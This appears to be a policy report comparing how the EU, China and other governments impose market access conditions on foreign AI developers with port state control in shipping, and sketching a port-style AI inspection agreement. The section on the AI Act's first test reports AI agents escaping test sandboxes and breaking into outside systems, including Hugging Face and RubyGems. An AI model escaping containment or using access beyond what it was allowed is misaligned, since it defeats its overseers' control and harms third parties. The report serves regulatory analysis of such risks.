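China could put pressure on Panama because Panamanian ships need Chinese ports. An AI developer has no ship to detain, but it needs customers. Several governments already set market access conditions for foreign AI companies, which are requirements a company must meet to offer its product in the country. The European Union has the most detailed conditions for the most capable AI models, and its executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. China makes companies register AI services before they offer them to the public. Elsewhere, privacy regulators have used older laws to take foreign chatbots off the market.

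### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is mainly a law about products, and its first article lists improving the internal market among its purposes. Under *Article 2*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Act reaches further for finished AI systems, covering a foreign company if people in the EU use the system's output.

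A developer in San Francisco comes under the EU's AI Act once it offers its model to customers in Lyon, whether or not the American government approves. An Australian officer could check a Costa Rican ship on the same basis, but the officer was enforcing a treaty that most of the world had accepted. The EU wrote the AI Act alone, which makes the Act more like the American double-hull rule of 1990.

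The Act's core requirements are common, however. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares European rules with American state laws and bills, and with voluntary industry commitments. Under all of them, developers are expected to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. The European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, so an American company has a better case for calling the Act's scope unilateral than for objecting to its basic duties.

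A developer from outside the EU must also appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, according to *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. On request, the representative must show the written appointment to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. This gives the Commission someone in Europe to deal with.

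If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why, according to a later paragraph reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX. Similarly, in shipping, Paris officers must inspect a ship if its classification society has withdrawn its approval for safety reasons. Both arrangements have the same weakness, because the developer chooses and pays the representative, much as a shipowner chooses and pays a surveyor.

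### What developers of the largest models must do

Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If anyone can freely download, use and modify a model, its developer is exempt from some duties, including appointing a representative. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

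According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack.

The Act also requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that it is developing such a model. Like the 24-hour notice that a ship gives before arriving in a Paris MoU port, this is not a request for permission. Once the developer has given notice, it can release its model without waiting for an answer.

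Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has stressed that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). But the developer does that evaluation itself, and CSIS notes that the Act does not require an outside one. The developer also writes the documents that come with the model, whereas a ship's certificates require a surveyor acting for its flag state to inspect the hull.

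Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that spells out how to meet these duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the best-known company that has not signed. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. The Paris members similarly inspect ships with a good record less often, but they use a published points system, while the AI Office has much more discretion.

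### From a request for documents to a withdrawal

Suppose an American developer reports that its new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the European Commission's AI Office doubts it. *Article 91*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, lets the Commission demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

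If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* in the same edition. It may ask for the source code or for access through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send the model questions. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

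Port inspections follow a similar order, in which the officer begins with the papers and needs a reason to go further. But an officer who does go further can look at the machinery in the engine room, while an evaluator using an API sees only how the model responds to the questions asked and depends on the developer to connect the same version that customers use.

The evaluators may find that the model gives dangerous help. If the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", *Article 93*, also in the Commission's edition, lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

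A developer that ignores one of these requests risks a fine. *Article 101* of the Commission's text sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information and refusing access for an evaluation. The 3 per cent limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

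A port officer can detain a ship the same afternoon, and it stays at the quay while the owner appeals. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This procedure protects developers better than the port system protected owners of Panamanian ships in 2026. It also allows a dangerous model to stay on sale while the case continues, because the Commission has to rely on the developer to withdraw it.

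The AI Office has few inspectors. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission plans to add capacity for testing models, especially for cybersecurity, and wants it operational by 2027. The Office has far fewer models to check than the Paris members have ships, but evaluating one model competently takes much longer than walking through an engine room.

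### The first test of the Act

By late August the European Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One security question was whether developers test their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

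In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Google reported a similar case in September.

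OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office material voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins, including whether any victims were in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so it had not opened a formal case or fined anyone.

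#### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment when a product enters the market. On that view, the Commission has no authority over a model until it enters the market, even if the model breaks into a company's servers.

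The same paragraph ends with an exception that keeps testing in real-world conditions within the Act. The Commission could try to use this exception because the agents did act on real systems, but it probably has a better argument. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and the developers could answer that they meant to run a simulation and failed to contain it.

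The Commission has a stronger argument based on the duties attached to models that do reach the market. It told Soares that a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's entire life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If that is right, a developer that sells a model in the EU is responsible for how safely it tested that model beforehand. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not protect a developer whose escaped model was already on the EU market when the test took place.

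A model that its developer never sells is harder for importing markets to control. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. This might cover a model that writes much of the software for a product sold in Europe, but it would not cover one that researchers only experiment with.

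Shipping lawyers disagree in much the same way about port rules on a ship's conduct at sea. In the AI cases, the model is on the European market but the test took place in an American laboratory. It helps the Commission that an escaped agent can damage a company in Europe within seconds, whereas most oil discharged in mid-ocean never reaches the port state.

Reporting has not worked smoothly either. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. A port state finds out about a ship when it arrives, but the AI Office may hear of an accident in a laboratory only if the developer reports it or someone outside notices.

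Even a successful case may not change the next model much. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model at issue and now uses another. AI models have no equivalent of a ship's IMO number to link a new model to its predecessor, so any record of past failures has to be tied to the company.

### Taking DeepSeek off the market

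Privacy regulators were quicker to act against foreign AI products because they could apply existing laws. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that soon led the download charts in many countries. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law.

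South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The regulator later found that the company had sent data to firms in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April. During the suspension, people who already had the app could still use it, and anyone could use the website.

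Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to meet European rules on sending data abroad or withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies had to consider the report but did not have to remove the app. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek only from government devices or agencies.

These measures concerned personal data and state security. None of the regulators had tested whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, so the cases show how a country can exclude an AI product but provide little evidence about enforcing safety rules. Blocking the app kept data from going to DeepSeek in China, the regulators' main concern, but it did not take the model off the market. DeepSeek's main model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained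 parameters and run it, and within days of its release Microsoft was offering it from its own servers.

### China's registration of AI services

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company draws up at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses nearly all of the questions it should refuse. Much of the testing concerns political content, so passing is weak evidence that a model is safe in other ways.

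The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. It can have a foreign service blocked for breaking the rules. Like the EU, China exempts research and internal use that the public cannot access.

It is hard to say how many foreign products this system has kept out, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China anyway. Apple sells phones there and needed AI features for them. In February 2025 the chairman of Alibaba, a large Chinese technology company, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI on iPhones sold in China. A developer that wants to sell its own model there doesn't have this option, because it would be offering a local partner's model instead.

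### Products withheld from Europe or changed for it

Developers have sometimes kept products out of Europe themselves. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer information about the use of personal data, a way to object to the use of that data for training, and an age check. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world that May but brought it to the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information.

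Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU in 2024 because of the bloc's competition rules, and released them there in April 2025. Meta cited an unpredictable regulatory environment in the EU when it withheld models that can process images as well as text. The weights of those models were on the internet, so Meta restricted their use through the licence, which gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Such a licence deters large companies with lawyers far more than it deters private users.

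In the first three cases the product arrived after a delay of weeks or months, sometimes with changes. They also show that a developer can close its service to one country almost at once, by refusing users whose connection or payment details come from there. Users can often get around this by disguising their connection, but a business that needs invoices and support is less likely to do so. These episodes concerned privacy and competition law, so they don't show whether the threat of exclusion also makes developers change how they build and test their most dangerous models.

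### When the developer's home country closes the gate

A home state can act much faster, as the United States showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that Anthropic could have complied only by firing its own foreign staff. The company instead suspended both models for all users on 13 June.

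Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the order ended. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Four days later it lifted the restrictions, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide. The security concerns arose because Mythos had shown a strong ability to find software weaknesses.

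The American government took two models off every market in one day. The Commission, by contrast, had not opened a formal investigation by early December, four months after its enforcement powers took effect. But the American order rested on export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, and there was no published safety standard that Anthropic could meet to get the models back on the market. Chatham House calls the American government's approach volatile and says it sends confusing signals.

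Importing countries had no say in this. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access within days. European politicians spoke of an American "kill switch", and a Commission spokesperson called the case further proof that Europe needed its own technology.

Such an order can also obstruct inspection. If the US government again barred foreigners from a model while the AI Office was evaluating it, the developer would have to break either American law or its duty under the AI Act to give access. A flag state has no comparable power to stop a port officer from boarding a ship in port.

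The home state also has better access before a release. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements that let an American government centre test their models in advance. These agreements are voluntary, as is the framework created by an executive order in June, under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. But a company that has just seen two models disappear from the market has a strong reason to take part. Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request.

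### How the powers compare with port state control

Importing markets have some version of most of the powers a port state uses against a single ship, but they lack the arrangements that connect ports. If South Korean officials find a fault in a model, they have no common database for sharing the finding with Brussels or Tokyo. Under the AI Act, companies report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the exchange of information across borders was among the clearest gaps.

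No one ranks the developers' home countries by their companies' records either. A ranking like the Paris one would be of little use now, because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. No AI regulator has publicly evaluated close to 30 models from one country, the equivalent of the Paris minimum for grading a flag. A record for each company would make more sense, as it does for ship managers.

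| Port state control | Closest power over foreign AI developers | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of arrival, 24 hours ahead | The developer notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk; in China it registers a public service before launch | Yes |
| Certificates issued for the flag state | Documentation written by the developer | Partial: no home state certifies the model |
| Ship risk profile | More questions for companies that have not signed the EU code | Partial: no published score |
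| Inspection | Evaluation through an API or the source code | Yes, but it depends on access from the developer |
| Detention until repair | The Commission asks for safeguards or a restriction, backed by fines | Partial: slower, and the developer must carry it out |
| Ban from all ports of a region | Withdrawal from the EU market; national orders against an app | Partial: no fixed periods, and copies of open-weight models remain |
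| Shared inspection database | None | No |
| Ranking of flag states | None | No |

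## What would port state control for AI look like?

An importing country can already question a foreign AI developer, test its model or close the market to it, but no agreement links regulators in the EU, South Korea and Canada the way the Paris memorandum links ports. Researchers have published several plans for such agreements since 2023. The plans borrow mostly from aviation and nuclear inspection, and writers on AI governance very rarely mention port state control by name.

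### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed proposal. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that enforce them. Each country's own regulator would license its developers, so the organisation would not certify companies or models. For example, a certified country might have to license every model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

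The proposal leaves oversight of companies to their home regulators mainly to protect trade secrets. International inspectors in an American laboratory would learn how it trains its models, and that knowledge could reach rival countries. But under home regulation, foreign buyers would have to trust a regulator whose work they can't see, much as port states once had to trust flag states' certificates.

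Members would enforce the rules through trade. They would admit an AI product only if its whole supply chain lay in certified countries. If a Canadian company built an accounting program on a model trained in an uncertified country, the other members would have to keep the program out, even if Canada itself were certified. Members could also refuse to sell chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

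Trager and colleagues also try to solve a common problem with sanctions. When a country breaks an agreement, each member that cuts off trade loses business, but all members share the benefit, so each would rather leave the punishment to the others. Under the stronger version of the proposal, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before the organisation certified it. The restrictions would then apply by default whenever another country lost its certificate. A member that wanted to keep trading with that country would have to change its law and could lose its own certificate and its access to the other markets, so members would need to act together to avoid enforcement.

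This works only if the organisation is willing to withdraw certificates. It could decertify a small country fairly easily, but decertifying the United States would require every member to stop buying most of the leading models. The proposal also suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, so the board might have to vote against its own most powerful members. Some of the collective action problem would then move from the members to the board.

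Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow. If the agreement survived at all, it might shrink to a weaker version in which each member chooses whether to restrict trade. Port state control is less fragile because an officer can inspect any ship that arrives, even if other ports don't. The Paris members, for example, continued their inspections after suspending Russia in 2022.

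The proposal cites a 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that trade measures work. The review found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims, and that trade and finance treaties are the main exception. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that a safety agreement with trade penalties would work.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests similar import restrictions and compares them to states closing their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards. It also suggests rewarding participating countries with access to advanced models or computing power. Three people, including Trager, worked on both papers, so the second adds little independent support.

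### How much can buyers demand?

In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish developer states, where companies build the leading models, from deployer states, where businesses adapt and use them. They argue that deployer states can enforce rules well against those local businesses. A Brazilian regulator can fine a Brazilian bank for using an unsafe chatbot without help from the US government. The market for such applications has many small companies and no dominant ones, and companies that follow the rules want the regulator to catch competitors that don't.

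Foreign developers are much harder to reach. Hacker and colleagues think only a handful of states can enforce their laws abroad, so they want deployer states to form coalitions in the bodies that write technical standards, where each national body usually has one vote. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law, so a standard that Brazil or Kenya helped write could affect how an American company enters the European market. But as Ho and colleagues point out, international standard-setting tends to be slow and AI changes quickly.

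Leicht, however, argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries other than the United States and China are very unlikely to build frontier models, so they will have to import them. An exporter could then raise prices, ration computing power or cut off supply, and importers can't stockpile AI as they do oil. If Leicht is right, a country that closes its market to a developer may hurt itself more than the developer.

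A group of importers would have more bargaining power than any one of them, and some governments have shown interest, though this does not yet amount to an agreement. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain plans to cooperate with countries including France, Germany and Canada. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) quotes a policy advocate who attributes the experts' interest in a coalition partly to distrust of the American government. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional.

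### Treaty clauses on countries that stay out

Proposals for a binding AI treaty treat outsiders much more harshly than shipping treaties do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence.

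Under article VI of the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-party states. According to the commentary, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips remotely or using members' models. Article XII covers countries that pursue superintelligence, including those that never signed. Members would usually begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, but as a last resort they could use cyberattacks or military strikes.

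MARPOL has no such reach, because its members can act on a non-member's ship only when it enters their ports. Scher and colleagues go further because they believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right, refusing to buy the product would not protect anyone. Market access conditions are better suited to harms that come from using the product, such as a chatbot helping people make weapons.

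Chip controls also depend on a different group of countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation. According to the paper, only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled type of nuclear equipment. This makes chips easier to control, but the power belongs to the few countries that host those companies, and a country like Portugal, which can refuse to buy a model, has no chips to withhold.

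ICT4Peace (2026) puts more weight on rewards. It argues that a binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support only if it also promises access to AI, for example through shared regional computing power and help adapting open models. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

Exit is a serious problem for any treaty that limits development, but not for a port inspection agreement, because it holds back no member's industry and a country that leaves gains no head start. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training signed by the NATO countries and China but not by others. Members might want to leave if an outsider bought enough chips to catch up. Finke recommends four months' notice before withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data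 centre has taken so far.

Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) describes the discussion of enforcement as "only just emerging" and looks for lessons in the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals rather than states.

### Judging the state, the developer or the product

Plans for AI often conflate three designs that aviation regulators treat as separate. A regulator can judge the country that supervises a company, the company itself, or the product when it arrives.

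If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a government's oversight falls short of international standards, it can restrict all of that country's airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and no Mexican airline could add flights to the United States until September 2023, however well it maintained its own aircraft. Similarly, if a government tolerates illegal fishing and ignores a warning, the EU can bar all fish caught by vessels under that country's flag, as it did with Cameroon in 2023.

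One such decision covers a whole industry and puts direct pressure on the government. But it also punishes careful companies for their government's failures and lets careless ones benefit from a good regulator's reputation. The second problem would be severe for AI because most of the leading developers are in two countries, and if the United States were certified, every American developer would pass.

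The EU also keeps a list of individual airlines that may not fly there. An AI regulator could likewise judge a developer by its security, testing and past incidents. This record would still be relevant after the developer replaced a model, and it could cover conduct in the laboratory that a test of the finished product would miss. However, the developer would have to supply much of the evidence.

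European inspectors also check foreign aircraft on the ground. The AI equivalent is to test the model itself, which requires less trust in the developer or its government. But a test of the finished model can't show whether the developer kept it secure during training, and the result covers only the version the inspectors tested.

Port state control starts by inspecting the ship and uses the results to rate its manager, its surveyor and its flag. Trager and colleagues propose starting with the country instead, so that its AI products could enter only if it was certified. Their proposal would exclude a safe model from an uncertified country, whereas port state control could admit it after an inspection.

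They miss this difference in their account of shipping. They describe the IMO's audits of member states and say that other countries may detain or turn away ships if the flag state falls short. But the Paris members do not require a good audit result, and rely on detentions to tell good flags from bad ones.

### A port-style agreement, part by part

No published proposal for AI combines the main parts of port state control. The sketch below is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

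Suppose the AI authorities of the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea sign a memorandum. Like the Paris members, they would rely on national law for their powers, and some would need new laws before they could block a model. Port officers enforce treaties, but AI has no treaty with comparable technical requirements, so the authorities would also need a common standard.

Markets could begin with duties that European rules and American state laws already share, such as a published safety framework and a risk assessment, and add a short list of tests. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

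#### No more favourable treatment

Member states would apply the standard to every sufficiently powerful model on their markets, and give models from states that had not joined no more favourable treatment. A home state that joined could test its developers' models and issue certificates. Officials in the other member states would accept a certificate unless they had clear grounds to doubt it, such as repeated reports that users could get around the model's safeguards.

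A model from a non-party state would have no certificate, so it would need a full test. If China stayed out, a Chinese developer could still sell in Seoul once its model passed, but it might have to wait longer than a certified competitor. That would give the developer a reason to want China to join.

Officials would have to check that the model on sale is the one the home state certified. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can show that two copies of a model are identical, but someone with access to the developer's servers would have to calculate it. Officials without that access could give the certified copy and the public service the same prompts and compare the answers. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a developer can change a service's instructions or filters without changing the model.

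Port state control for AI would also require a way to tell which models are powerful enough to be covered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the amount of computation used in training depends on the model's design and its training data. An evaluator who could see both could check the developer's figure for computation, but ordinary API access doesn't show either.

#### A risk profile for developers

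The members could not test every version of every model thoroughly, but they could score each developer's latest model, as the Paris members score ships, and treat four or more points as high risk.

| Criterion | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 2 if the model is close to an agreed limit in any of the four areas | Results from a government institute or independent evaluator |
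| Autonomy | 1 if the developer sells it as an agent that can run programs or spend money | Product documents and trial use |
| Testing | 1 if only the developer has tested it | A signed report from an outside evaluator |
| Company record | 2 for two or more serious incidents or blocks in 36 months | Reports from the developer, victims and other members |
| Home state | 1 if it has not joined or has a poor record | Membership list and shared test results |

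Officials would fully test a high-risk model at launch and every three months after that. For other certified models, they would check the documents and fully test a random third of new versions.

For example, a coding agent that is close to the limit for cyberattacks would score three points if its developer had a clean record, an outside evaluator had tested the agent, and the developer's home state were a member in good standing. If the developer's models had broken into other companies' systems twice during tests, the agent would score five and be rated high risk.

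The profile counts incidents as well as blocks because, in shipping, detentions have proved a poor guide to serious accidents. The record belongs to the company, so it would remain if the developer withdrew the model or moved its headquarters to a more lenient country. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call such moves "regulatory venue shopping", and the closest equivalent in shipping is flag hopping. A developer could still try to escape its record by setting up a new company, as shipowners do, so officials would need to check who owns the new company and who works there.

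#### Shared test results

Governments already cooperate on some tests. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes an international network of AI safety institutes that tests frontier models jointly. After Britain's institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from its work, Reuters reported. The memorandum would turn this occasional cooperation into a permanent record.

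Each entry in the database would record the version tested, the access the evaluators had, the tests they ran and how long they spent. It would also list the faults they found and whether the developer had fixed them. The public could see a summary, but instructions for making a model help with a weapon would have to stay secret. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty similarly lets officials receive a summary of the results but gives them no access to other countries' models.

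A second institute could repeat some of the tests without knowing the first institute's results, to check that the evaluators were competent and fair. In studies of port inspections, it is hard to separate the strictness of the officer from the condition of the ship, but two institutes can test exactly the same model. The developer would have to keep a copy of the tested version, since it might otherwise change the model between the two tests.

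#### A temporary block

The equivalent of detaining a ship would be suspending a model in a member's market until the developer fixed a serious fault. For example, the members might agree to suspend a model if an evaluator without training in biology could repeatedly get usable instructions from it for making a dangerous virus. The evidence would be a complete log of the questions and answers, which the developer could examine and a second institute could reproduce. The suspension would end when the model passed a new test. Until then, hospitals and other essential users could go back to an older, approved version.

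*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from the American order against Anthropic's models that suspending a model at short notice is technically easy. An importing country could order the developer to stop serving customers in that country. Amodei's proposal would let a government block or reverse a model's release if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk.

But a block would cost a developer less than a detention costs a shipowner, because a detained ship earns nothing while a blocked model keeps earning in every other country. If a country provides 4 per cent of a developer's revenue, a two-week block there costs about 0.15 per cent of its annual revenue. If all the members together provide 35 per cent and block the model jointly for two weeks, the cost is about 1.3 per cent.

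The memorandum could therefore extend a block to all members once a second institute had confirmed the fault. Requiring confirmation would also make it harder for one government to use a block as a weapon in an unrelated dispute, as China appears to have used detentions against Panama. A third block within 36 months could lead to a ban of at least three months on the developer's new models.

#### A ranking of home states

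The members could grade home states with the Paris formula, counting tests as inspections and blocks as detentions, but there are so few models that the grades would be nearly useless. At the Paris standard of 7 per cent, a country would need at least 50 tests with no blocks to reach the white list. With 60 tests in three years, one block would keep it off the white list, and eight would put it on the blacklist. Almost every country would therefore be on the grey list or have too few tests to be graded.

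The tests would not be independent of one another either. If five companies accounted for all 60, one careless company could put its whole country on the blacklist.

A more useful measure would be how often a home state certifies a model that later fails abroad. If American officials had certified 20 models and other members found serious faults in four of them, members would have reason to examine American certificates more closely. Port officers judge surveyors in much the same way. For each model they blocked, members would need to record whether the home state had tested for that fault and whether the developer had changed the model since certification.

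## Would the threat of losing a market change what an AI developer does?

Countries that block a model together can take more from its developer than one country can alone. Whether that changes the developer's behaviour depends on what it would cost to obey. A developer that cares only about money will comply when:

chance of being caught × profit lost in the markets that act together > cost of complying

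### Three invented developers

Suppose the members of an agreement shut a developer out of their markets for one year if they catch it breaking the rules. Complying costs $500 million a year, mostly for outside testing, better security and later releases. An American developer and a Chinese developer each make $6 billion a year in profit. The American company makes a third of its profit in the members' markets, and the Chinese company makes a twentieth of its profit there. Another developer gives its model's weights away and earns only $20 million in those markets, from support contracts.

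| Developer | Profit in the members' markets | Expected loss if the chance of being caught is 40% | Complying pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | $2,000 million | $800 million | 25% |
| Chinese | $300 million | $120 million | Never |
| Open-weight | $20 million | $8 million | Never |

The Chinese developer would rather lose the members' markets than comply, even if it were certain to be caught. If the rules cost only $50 million a year, it would comply once the chance of being caught rose above 17 per cent, but the open-weight developer would still refuse. Cheaper rules may therefore persuade a company with little to lose to comply, while hiring more inspectors would not.

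A developer can also comply only in the markets that require it. An AI company can give users in Rotterdam a version with stricter filters, whereas a shipowner can't change a ship's hull between Singapore and Rotterdam. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that foreign companies tend to follow strict EU rules worldwide when separate versions would be impractical or expensive.

Local compliance is enough if the rule protects local users, for example from bad medical advice. It does little to stop someone in another country from designing a virus with the unfiltered version. Against dangers like that, the members would need conditions that a developer can't meet in one market only, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. Outsiders have trouble checking many of these conditions because they concern what happens inside the company.

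### What developers earn abroad

Anthropic has published detailed accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, gives total revenue for that year as $4.6 billion. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

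If a third of Anthropic's sales are still foreign, and half of those are in countries that act together, about $11 billion of revenue a year is at stake. The lost profit would be smaller. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, though some of that paid for training new models, which the company would do anyway. If each lost dollar of sales reduced profit by about 40 cents, a year's exclusion from those countries would cost $4.5 billion. Anthropic would then have a reason to follow a rule that cost $500 million to comply with if the chance of being caught were above 11 per cent.

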